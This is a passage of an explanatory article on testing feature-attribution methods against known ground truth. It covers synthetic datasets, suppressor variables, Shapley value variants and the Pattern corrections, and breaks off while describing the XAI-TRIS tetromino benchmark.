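# Testing explanations against a known truth: synthetic data, and why real images resist it

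## What is a ground-truth test of an explanation, and why use synthetic data for it?

Deep neural networks compute their outputs using millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly. An explanation method takes a trained model, and usually one input, and reports what the model's output depends on. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI (XAI). Many of the methods produce a feature attribution, which scores each input feature by importance. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores are shown as a heatmap over the picture.

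People act on these explanations. A clinician may consult a heatmap to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that American lenders must state the principal reasons for turning down an applicant, and that researchers have proposed using explanation methods to write these statements. The explanations therefore need to be checked, but for a network trained on real data, nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with.

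A ground-truth test avoids this by having the tester write the process that generates the data and decide which features determine the label. The tester then trains a model on the data and compares the explanation with those features.

### How the methods arrive at an attribution

Six methods come up again and again:

- The plain gradient is the derivative of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel, that is, how fast the score would move if that pixel changed slightly.
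- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image (often all black) to the real one, and multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel's value.
- LIME switches patches of the image on and off at random, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients become the attribution.
- SHAP approximates the Shapley value from game theory: the average change in the output when a feature joins a set of other features, taken over all the sets it could join.
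- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, splitting each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels.
- Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up, and stretches the coarse result over the image.

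Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that the methods in their survey all use a linear approximation somewhere. Because networks are not linear and the methods apply the approximation in different places, their answers can differ a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a standard case, the saturated feature. For example, the one-input model $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.5)})$ climbs from almost 0 at $x=0$ to almost 1 at $x=1$ and is nearly flat at both ends. At $x=1$ the gradient is about 0.07, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.99, the whole difference in output. Both numbers are calculated correctly, and it is easy to see where each comes from because the formula is known, which would not be the case with a network of fifty layers.

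Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a bird, but the heatmap explaining that label highlights the reeds behind the bird and not the bird itself. The network may have learned to associate reeds with this species, in which case the heatmap is accurate. Or the network may be using the beak and plumage, in which case the explanation method has failed. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that we can't tell which is true by looking at the heatmap.

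A heatmap that sits squarely on the object is also ambiguous, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*. The model and the explanation method may both be working, or the model may be using the background while a faulty method highlights the object anyway. In the second case, the method's error hides the model's, and the viewer trusts a bad model.

### Substitutes for a known answer

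The most popular substitute is the deletion test. The tester ranks the pixels by attribution, overwrites them step by step with some fill-in value, starting with the top-ranked ones, and tracks the class score. The faster the score drops, the better the heatmap is judged to be. The insertion test works in reverse, starting from an empty image and adding the top-ranked pixels first. The idea is sensible, but the result depends a good deal on the choice of fill-in value, because a pixel can't be removed from an image, only replaced.

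Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using one network and over 2,000 images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs. Changing the fill-in value changed the ranking of the methods. They also proved that the problem arises even for linear models. For example, suppose the score is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the two pixels have the values 0.1 and 0.9. Overwriting a pixel with zero lowers the score by 0.2 for the first pixel and 0.9 for the second, so the second ranks as more important, which agrees with Integrated Gradients. With the same model and image, adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by 1.0 on average for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first now ranks higher, which agrees with the plain gradient.

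Overwritten images also look unlike anything in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which researchers blanked out regions of a photograph of a flatworm, and the network's answers became crossword, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling. The pattern of holes had changed the output, regardless of what the holes covered. Picard and colleagues tried a range of common fill-ins and found none that both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. They found that the insertion test gives steadier rankings, but 80% of its score comes from images far from the training data, so the steadiness is little reason to trust the test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists two more settings that affect the result, the size of the patches and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one.

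One fix is to delete the pixels and then retrain the network on the altered images, so that its training data includes such images. In a well-known benchmark that does this, several attribution methods did about as well as a random ranking. But this tests the retrained network rather than the one the explanation was about.

Comparing heatmaps with human annotations avoids this tampering. In one common version, which Mucsányi and colleagues describe, the tester keeps the part of the heatmap above 20% of its maximum, draws the tightest box around the largest connected piece, and counts a success if that box and an annotator's box overlap by at least half. This comparison doesn't use the trained model, so if the network relies on the reeds, an accurate heatmap fails, while one that wrongly highlights the annotated object passes. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a trivial heatmap focused on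 the centre of the picture can do well, presumably because photographers put their subjects there. The comparison measures plausibility, meaning agreement with what people expect.

The remaining, more modest substitute is to replace the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and check whether the heatmap changes. If it hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on what the network had learned. Guided Backpropagation, once admired for its crisp pictures, failed this check. Its heatmaps kept the outline of a bird throughout the randomization, and Mucsányi and colleagues call the method close to an edge detector. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but passing is weak evidence. A method that scrambled the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because the speckle would change with the weights.

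Dembinsky and colleagues found over 400 such measures in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 measures. Eighteen of the groups directly target faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the features that actually change the model's output. Dembinsky and colleagues catalogued the measures but did not test them.

Others have tested the metrics, with discouraging results. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) obtained perfect explanations from a decision tree, whose every step can be inspected, and scored them with the metrics. This was a ground-truth test of the metrics rather than of explanations. Even the best metric was 30% off the value a perfect explanation should receive, and the researchers judged the current metrics too unreliable for real use. *Local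 Additive Feature Attribution* reports earlier work in which the method at the top of one metric's ranking was often at the bottom of another's. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes how Poppi and colleagues showed that Fake-CAM, an absurdly wrong heatmap, could beat leading methods on existing metrics.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing criteria rather than error. Suppose a classifier gives "bird" its full score whenever an image contains a beak or a wing. For an image with both, an explanation names only the beak. The beak alone is enough for the full score, so the explanation is sufficient. But deleting the beak doesn't change the score, because the wing is still there, so the explanation fails the criterion of comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of these two criteria, and a third that checks how well the attribution predicts changes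 in the score, can rank the same two explanations in the opposite order to the others. They argue that "faithfulness" leaves the choice of criterion open, and that whoever runs an evaluation has to justify that choice. That seems right, and it applies to synthetic tests as well, where a known answer helps only once the tester has decided what the explanation is supposed to show.

### A known generative model

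Still, an answer from outside would be a large improvement. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trace much of the unreliability to its absence, and compare the situation to judging how well an algorithm has grouped some data when nobody knows the true groups. A known generative model supplies that answer. It is a data-generating process whose parts the tester wrote, and one can set it out as

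$$p(x,y) = \int p(z)\,p(y \mid z)\,p(x \mid z)\,dz.$$

Here $x$ is the observed data, such as the pixels of an image, $y$ is the label, and $z$ stands for the hidden factors, such as shape, pose and lighting, from which the process produces the image.

The first term, $p(z)$, sets how often each combination of hidden factors occurs, including which factors tend to occur together. The second, $p(y \mid z)$, is the label rule, which gives the probability of each label given the factors. The third, $p(x \mid z)$, is the mapping from factors to data; for images it is a drawing program or renderer. The integral sums over every setting of the factors that could have produced a given image and label, because the model is trained only on $x$ and $y$. The image and label are connected only through $z$, so any information the image carries about the label comes from factors the tester chose.

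FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial bird images that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from, has this form. The hidden factors include the variant of each body part (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings), the label rule assigns particular combinations of variants to 50 classes, and a renderer draws the bird.

The same authors also use a much smaller example with three numbers between 0 and 1. The label is positive when

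$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

In this case the third term is trivial, since the hidden factors are the data. The second and third inputs together contribute at most 0.375, so no example is labeled positive without a contribution from the first. The first contributes at most 0.5, so it is never enough alone. For photographs, the third term is the obstacle because nobody can write it down.

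### The test as a recipe

1. Write the process: the hidden factors, the label rule, and the mapping to the data. The features that the tester ties to the label in this way are the planted features. Record where they sit in each sample.
2. Sample a training set and a separate test set.
3. Train a model on the first and check on the second that it has learned the task.
4. Run the explanation method on test inputs.
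5. Score each attribution against the planted features, for instance by the share of the total attribution that falls on them, or by whether the top-ranked pixel does.
6. Compare the score with chance.

The last step is important but easy to skip. A planted square of 16 by 16 pixels covers 6.25% of a 64 by 64 image, so a heatmap of pure noise will on average put 6.25% of its attribution there. A method that puts 25% there does four times better than chance, though three quarters of its attribution is still in the wrong place. Noise is also a weak baseline. An edge detector that doesn't use the model at all will beat it whenever the planted shape has sharper edges than its surroundings, so a careful tester includes an edge detector in the comparison.

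Step 3 assumes, without saying so, that an accurate model uses the features the tester intended. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, explains in its online catalogue of metrics that the comparison in step 5 makes sense only if this is true. It therefore treats synthetic data as a test of faithfulness only where the data allow a single rationale, and notes that synthetic datasets do not always meet this condition. It also passes on the advice to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. That helps, but a model can be right, and confident, for a reason the tester never thought of, so knowing which features were planted in the data does not establish which ones the model uses.

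### What the tester gains

The most obvious benefit of synthetic data is a standard that does not depend on the explanation method, the fill-in colour or anyone's idea of a sensible heatmap, because the record of planted features exists before anyone draws a heatmap.

Synthetic data also lets the tester change one difficulty at a time. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces a library of synthetic tables in which the tester can set the correlation between features. SHAP in its usual form assumes that features are independent. On real data, the tester can only suspect that correlated features are distorting its output, because real datasets differ from one another in many ways at once. On these tables, the tester can raise the correlation, keep the label rule fixed, and see how the attributions change.

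Samples are unlimited, and some quantities that real data only allow one to estimate become exact. A table with 20 yes-or-no features has over a million subsets of features, and a true Shapley value of the kind Liu and colleagues compute requires the model's average output given the values in each of them. Most of those combinations will occur in few rows of a real dataset or in none. When the tester wrote the distribution, the conditional averages follow from it. (The number of subsets stays as large as before, so the calculation is still slow.)

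Synthetic data also allows edits that leave no artefacts. An intervention changes one part of an input and holds the rest fixed, to test how the model's output changes. Removing a bird's wings from a photograph means painting something over them. In FunnyBirds, the process that generates the image also has the background behind the wings, so the edited image shows exactly what the scene would look like without them, and the drop in the class score measures how much the wings mattered to the model's output. FunnyBirds also includes birds with missing parts in its training data, so that a wingless bird is not an unfamiliar input. A small drawback is that the network under test has trained on incomplete birds, which would rarely appear in the training data of a classifier of real birds.

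Finally, the tester can trace a failure to its cause. If a plain gradient misses a planted feature, the tester can check whether the feature sits on a flat stretch of the model's response, as in the one-input example above. The tester can then generate inputs on the steep stretch and see whether the feature shows up in the gradient. This isn't possible with the bird in the reeds, because nobody can produce the same photograph with only the suspected cause changed.

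## Should an explanation be true to the data or true to the model?

A tester who has planted features in synthetic data can check an explanation against either of two ground truths. The data ground truth is the set of features tied to the label in the process that generated the data. The model ground truth, which is the standard for faithfulness, is the set of features that change the trained model's output, whether or not they are tied to the label. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw the same distinction and use the model as their standard, even where it relies on correlations that its developers would not want.

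The right answer key for an explanation depends on what its reader wants to know. A biologist who trains a network to predict a disease from gene activity is interested in the disease, and uses the network to find genes worth studying. If the explanation highlights a gene with no connection to the disease, the biologist may waste months of laboratory work on it. An engineer debugging the same network needs to know everything that can change its output, including inputs that shouldn't.

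### A feature that helps without being informative

Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the severity of a disease, $s$. A blood marker $x_1$ rises with severity, but every patient also has a personal baseline level $d$ that has nothing to do with the disease. A second measurement, $x_2$, records the baseline alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Let $s$ and $d$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average severity is 0. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. With $x_1$ alone, the best estimate is $x_1/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. With $x_2$ alone, the doctor's best estimate is the average severity for every patient.

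The baseline measurement is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the label but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same pair of equations and mentions a model that detects epilepsy from one brain region but works best when it also has a noise reading from an unaffected region. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease marker whose baseline differs between the sexes. A good model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex, and a clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues,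 2026) suggests lighting and weather as possible suppressors in photographs.

In the blood-marker example, the data ground truth is $x_1$ and the model ground truth is both features. The plain gradient equals the model's weights, $(1, -1)$, for every patient. This is correct as an account of the model, but half of the attribution is on the wrong feature when judged against the data. The size of a suppressor's weight is also a poor guide to the disease. If the second instrument reported the baseline in values ten times smaller, the model would need a weight of $-10$ to cancel the same noise.

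### Correcting the weights

A 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and six co-authors offers a correction for linear models, usually called Pattern, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. Here $x_1$ has variance 2, because it contains both $s$ and $d$, while $x_2$ has variance 1, and the covariance between them is 1. So

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

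The product is the covariance of each feature with the model's output, $s$, so a feature that contains no $s$, such as the suppressor, scores zero. The 2014 paper presents this as a move from a backward model, which predicts the label from the features, to a forward model, which describes how the label shows up in the features.

The correction works only if the model has cancelled the noise properly. The output of a cruder model, $f = x_1$, still contains the baseline. As a result, the same multiplication gives $(2, 1)$, so $x_2$ gets a positive score even though the model doesn't use it and it has no tie to the disease. Pattern therefore shows which features vary with the output, and this matches the data ground truth only when the output is a good estimate of the label.

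### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

The same choice between data and model comes up inside SHAP, because the Shapley values it approximates depend on what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $D$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

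where the sum runs over all sets that leave $i$ out. For two features this is just the average over the two orders of adding them:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

and likewise for $\phi_2$.

For a patient with $s = 2$ and $d = 1$, the measurements are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the output is $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$. When neither measurement is known, the expected output $v(\varnothing)$ is 0. The model can't run with a feature missing, so the two remaining values, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, depend on what replaces the missing feature.

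The marginal version draws the missing feature from its overall distribution, as if the features were independent. The average of $x_2$ is 0, so knowing only $x_1$ gives $v(\{1\}) = 3 - 0 = 3$. Knowing only $x_2$ gives $v(\{2\}) = 0 - 1 = -1$. The Shapley values are then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 + 1) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(-1 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 3) = -1.$$

The conditional version draws the missing feature from its distribution given the known one. On average, half of a marker reading of 3 is baseline, so $x_2$ has an expected value of 1.5 and $v(\{1\}) = 3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. A baseline of 1 implies an expected marker reading of 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Now

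$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 1.75, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 1.5) = 0.25.$$

Both pairs add up to the output of 2, but the suppressor's value changes sign. Its marginal value is $-1$ because this patient's baseline is one unit above average and the model subtracts it. Its conditional value depends on which feature is known first. If the marker is known first, the baseline turns out to be lower than expected, so more of the marker reading must come from the disease, and the estimate rises from 1.5 to 2. If the baseline is known first, it contributes nothing. The conditional value is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25.

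Running the crude model $f = x_1$ through the same calculations, for the same patient, shows what each method responds to.

| Attribution to $(x_1, x_2)$ | Model $x_1 - x_2$ | Model $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (gradient) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Marginal Shapley | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| Conditional Shapley | (1.75, 0.25) | (2.5, 0.5) |

The weights and the marginal values give $x_2$ a score only when the model uses it. The conditional values give it a score in both cases, even though neither the model nor the disease depends on $x_2$ in the second. People often call conditional Shapley values "true to the data", but the phrase refers to correlations among the inputs, not to whether the values pick out the features tied to the label.

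*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which popularized the phrase, argued that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. The literature often calls the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. Liu and colleagues cite two examples from that paper: the marginal version suits explaining why a model rejected a loan application, and the conditional version suits a search for the genes behind the response to a drug. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) adds that marginal fill-in can create impossible people, such as teenage grandmothers. That does little harm if the aim is to map the model's decision boundary, and regulators may even want to know how a model treats odd cases. It does more harm if the explanation is meant to cover the model together with the population it serves. *Statistical and Structural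 Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

A third version is based on what would happen if somebody changed a feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that for linear models this can agree with the marginal version, the conditional version or neither, depending on what causes what. If a hidden bodily trait drives both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the causal answer is the marginal one, $(3, -1)$. But suppose $x_2$ drives $x_1$, as age drives blood pressure. Setting $x_2$ to 1 then raises the expected $x_1$ by 1, so the expected output stays at 0, while setting $x_1$ to 3 does not change $x_2$. The values are then $(2.5, -0.5)$. The two cases produce identical data, so no amount of data on these two features could determine which answer to use.

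### Why the conditional version needs a known distribution

The conditional calculation above took one line because the distribution was known. For normally distributed features, the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1] = \mu_2 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, x_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}\,(x_1 - \mu_1) = 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 1.5,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the two features. With real patients, somebody would have to estimate this from people whose marker reading is close to 3, and such matches run out quickly as the number of features grows.

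To compute an exact conditional Shapley value, the tester needs the whole distribution, which nobody has for real data. The averages and covariances aren't enough. Suppose the disease has only two states, $s = 1$ and $s = -1$, equally likely. Severity still has mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance matrix is unchanged. But a marker reading of 3 now makes $s = 1$ almost certain, so the expected output given $x_1$ is about 1.0 instead of the 1.5 that the normal distribution gave.

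Liu and colleagues mainly use synthetic data this way in their library, XAI-Bench. They compute the true conditional Shapley values from the known distribution and correlate them with each method's attributions. A perfect method scores 1 and random numbers score about 0. For a small neural network trained on a non-linear task, with every pair of features correlated at 0.5, SHAP scored 0.810 and LIME 0.711. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP that estimates how features depend on one another, scored 0.930. A method called breakDown scored −0.127, slightly worse than random, although it came first on another of the library's metrics.

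They also made a synthetic copy of a table of wines. They drew its 11 features from a normal distribution with the real table's covariances and took the quality ratings from a model fitted to the real wines. For a decision tree trained on the copy, SHAPR scored 0.945, SHAP 0.825 and LIME 0.745, much the same ranking as before. These scores are exact for the copy but are less informative about real wines, whose features may not follow a normal distribution.

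Raising the correlation between features lowered most methods' scores on the library's faithfulness metric. This metric removes each feature in turn, fills it in from the others using the true conditional distribution, and correlates the change in output with the attribution. On a linear task with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. As the correlation approached 1, LIME's score dropped by as much as 90%. Part of this drop surely comes from the choice of metric. When features are almost copies of one another, the filled-in value is close to the original, so the output barely moves, whatever weight the model gives the feature. LIME estimates how the output responds when patches or features change separately, so the metric penalizes it for measuring something different.

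### The case for requiring a tie to the label

Haufe, Wilming and their co-workers object to giving suppressors non-zero attributions, whichever fill-in is used. Their criterion, the statistical association property, allows a feature a non-zero attribution only if it is statistically associated with the label. They consider this necessary, but not sufficient, for most of what people want from explanations.

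Much of their argument concerns how people read an explanation. A doctor who sees that a model relies on a variable unrelated to the disease may reject a good model or, if they don't know the variable is unrelated, mistake it for a risk factor. Someone trying to change an outcome may act on the wrong variable. Lowering the recorded value of $x_2$ raises the model's estimate of severity but doesn't make anyone sicker. *Feature salience* (2026) gives an example from image classification. If a watermark appears equally often in both classes and the model uses it only to remove noise, "correcting" the model may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

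Haufe and colleagues also argue that you can't tell from the model's formula alone whether a feature is informative. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent measurements and the quantity to predict was their difference, such as income minus spending. The best model would again be $x_1 - x_2$, but both features would now be informative. An explanation computed only from the formula would be the same in both situations.

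They also question whether the blood-marker model "uses" $x_2$ at all. Its output is $s$, which is independent of $d$. If $x_2$ drives $x_1$, even a real change in a patient's $x_2$ does not change the output, because $x_1$ changes with it and the two changes cancel. The same can happen with a protected attribute in a hiring model. A non-zero weight on sex may remove differences between men and women that have nothing to do with job performance, making the output less dependent on sex.

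### How popular methods do on this criterion

Wilming, Budding and colleagues turned the two-feature example into a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images. Each image is the sum of a signal whose sign depends on the class, a distractor whose strength varies at random regardless of the class, and correlated noise. The signal occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore corresponds to $x_2$. It contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left corner.

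They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. They then measured how often a method ranks a signal pixel above a pixel without signal. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, as did two versions of permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the samples and records how much worse the model gets. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did only moderately well, even though the researchers ran SHAP with the option that accounts for correlated features. Pattern and two extensions of it to neural networks came close to 1, as did FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature's value.

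Judged against the data, some of the errors were large. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which holds only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which holds only the signal.

The benchmark suits Pattern unusually well. The answer key lists the pixels tied to the class, and Pattern calculates each pixel's covariance with the output of a classifier that is nearly always right, so it comes close to calculating the key. The researchers also found that the two neural-network extensions produced nearly the same heatmap for a single image as for the whole dataset. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same two corners, but it would be a serious weakness when explaining a particular image.

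Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the results by algebra, which rules out an accident of sampling or settings. They studied two features, one containing the label plus noise and the other containing only noise, with a correlation $c$ between the two noises. If the noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best classifier has weights in the ratio

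$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

In one of their settings, with $c = 0.8$ and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. In other settings, it is more than twice that of the informative feature, so keeping only the top-ranked features wouldn't remove the suppressor.

For this classifier they derived non-zero attributions to the suppressor from the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance, both versions of SHAP and other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation in its standard form fails in the same way. Counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes to an input that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor. Pattern and FIRM give the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. So does a version of the Shapley value based on the share of variance a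 linear model explains, but only if the calculation reuses one trained model. Retraining the model for every subset of features makes the suppressor's attribution non-zero again.

The deletion test has the same problem by this criterion. In the blood-marker example, setting the weight of $x_2$ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and doing the same to $x_1$ raises it to 2. A metric that gives a higher score to explanations naming features whose removal increases the error will therefore favor one that names the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such metrics can't validate the methods because the metrics share the methods' flaw.

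### Extending the correction to non-linear models

The Pattern correction assumes a linear model. Gjølbye and colleagues extend it to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which has three steps. First, LIME or a similar method fits a linear model that approximates the network around the input. Next, PatternLocal applies this linear model to the training data, counting examples close to the input more heavily. Finally, it replaces each of the linear model's weights with the covariance between the corresponding feature and the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

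Their small example has three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are now independent signals. The label is positive when $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $s_1 s_2$, so its sign gives the label exactly, and $x_3$ is a suppressor. For an input with $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the gradient is $(1, 2, 1)$, which makes the suppressor as important as $x_1$. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ each have variance 1, multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the data gives $(1, 2, 0)$.

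The derivation assumes that features are correlated near the input as they are in the whole dataset. This is roughly true in a wide neighbourhood. In a very narrow one, the data vary by roughly the same amount in every direction, so the covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and multiplying by it changes almost nothing. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood that covers a fairly large part of the data to identify a suppressor, which conflicts with the aim of explaining one input.

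On synthetic images of tetromino shapes, PatternLocal mostly beat the other methods. It did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions in known positions. Across all regions of the image, it placed 96.9% of its attribution outside the lesions, compared with 97.1% for LIME and 89.4% for Integrated Gradients. Two edge detectors that ignore the model did slightly better than PatternLocal, at about 95%. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that users look only at the most important regions, and report that PatternLocal's attributions lay closest to the lesions once they discarded every region scoring below 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

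They also tuned the settings of PatternLocal and LIME against the known answers on separate validation images, which is impossible when the answers are unknown. They acknowledge that PatternLocal needs training examples that are near each input and roughly aligned with it. Brain scans are usually aligned, but photographs are not.

### The reply on behalf of the model

The reply is that a model which subtracts $x_2$ does use $x_2$, so a faithful explanation must show it. If $x_1$ stays at 3 and $x_2$ rises from 1 to 2, the output drops from 2 to 1. The corrected attribution $(1, 0)$ implies that the output should not change, so it describes the function incorrectly. The disease is unrelated to $x_2$, but that is a fact about patients and doesn't change what the function does with its inputs.

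Suppose the instrument that measures the baseline breaks and reports 0 for everyone. The model then outputs $s + d$, with a mean squared error of 1, which is as bad as guessing the average every time. A model trained on $x_1$ alone would have an error of 0.5. An engineer who had read $(1, 0)$ as a list of what the model depends on would have no reason to check that instrument, and might even have removed it to save money.

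The point about independence has a similar answer. The output is independent of the baseline only while $x_1$ contains exactly the amount of $d$ that the model subtracts. If another hospital uses a marker that isn't affected by the baseline, then $x_1 = s$ and the output becomes $s - d$, so patients with high baselines look healthier than they are. A weight on sex that removed a bias from one set of job applicants could introduce a bias in another. *Feature salience* is right that a model need not do worse on data without the suppressor, but this holds when the noise disappears from both the suppressor and the feature it contaminates, not when only one of them changes. An image without a watermark, for example, has no contamination, and the model subtracts nothing.

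The reply to someone interested in the disease is that an attribution to a suppressor describes the model, not the disease. They can check whether $x_2$ is correlated with $s$ in the data, without a model. An explanation method is useful because it describes the model, so a method that hides part of the model to protect the reader from a false inference is less useful. It would be better to tell the reader what kind of claim an attribution is.

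### What each side concedes

Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations. A developer may want to know every feature the model uses, for instance to drop the rest, and Haufe and colleagues say that most existing methods aim to provide this. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but add that even then an analysis that ignores the training distribution is insufficient. They also concede that a model may use only some of the informative features, so one of their two metrics largely ignores omissions and penalizes false positives.

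A more awkward concession is that their definition considers only one feature at a time. In the three-feature example, the label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. Neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$ alone gives any information about the label, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each independent of it. Read strictly, the definition requires all three features to score zero, so PatternLocal's answer of $(1, 2, 0)$ fails. Wilming, Budding and colleagues foresaw cases in which only combinations of features are informative, and left the right definition for future work. Extending the definition to include combinations isn't enough, because a suppressor is also informative in combination with other features. Once the doctor knows $x_1$, the baseline provides a great deal of information about $s$.

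On the other side, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues claim only that the model ground truth describes how the model reaches its output. If the model has learned a spurious pattern, a perfect explanation by their standard will show that pattern, and the reader can't treat it as a finding about the world. The reader also needs the data to find out whether $x_2$, with an attribution of $-1$, predicts a milder disease or cancels noise.

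The two sides disagree more about what "important" should mean than about the mathematics. The model ground truth seems the right standard for a claim about what a trained model depends on, and such a claim should include a suppressor, but a claim about the disease should not. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two by keeping only the features that pass both tests, which in the blood-marker example leaves $x_1$. Reporting the two tests separately would preserve more information, since an engineer may want to investigate a feature that the model uses but that has no tie to the label.

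In a synthetic test, the tester can also control how often the two keys disagree by choosing the noise. Noise correlated across pixels creates suppressors, so an attribution to the background may describe the model correctly even though the data key marks it as a mistake. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the model has no noise it can subtract, so no suppressors arise and an attribution to the background is much harder to defend.

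## How do explanation methods score on images built from known parts?

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2024) is a benchmark that first appeared in 2023. Its images show tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, against background noise that is either independent from pixel to pixel or correlated. The images are larger than the 8-by-8 ones in the earlier suppressor benchmark, and no linear model can solve three of the four tasks.

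### Tetrominoes on three backgrounds

Each image has 64 by 64 grey pixels, and most of the images come from one formula:

$$x = \alpha\,R(H(a)) + (1-\alpha)\,G(\eta).$$

The mask $a$ is 1 on the shape and 0 elsewhere. $H$ blurs its edges slightly, and $R$ moves and rotates the shape in one of the tasks. The noise $\eta$ has one independent value per pixel. $G$ either leaves it unchanged, which gives white noise, or blurs it with a Gaussian of width 10 pixels, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. A third kind of background uses ImageNet photographs instead of noise. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shape. Before mixing, the generator scales shapes and backgrounds to the same total energy (the sum of squared pixel values) over the dataset.

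The four tasks each have two classes:

- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left, the other an L near the bottom right.
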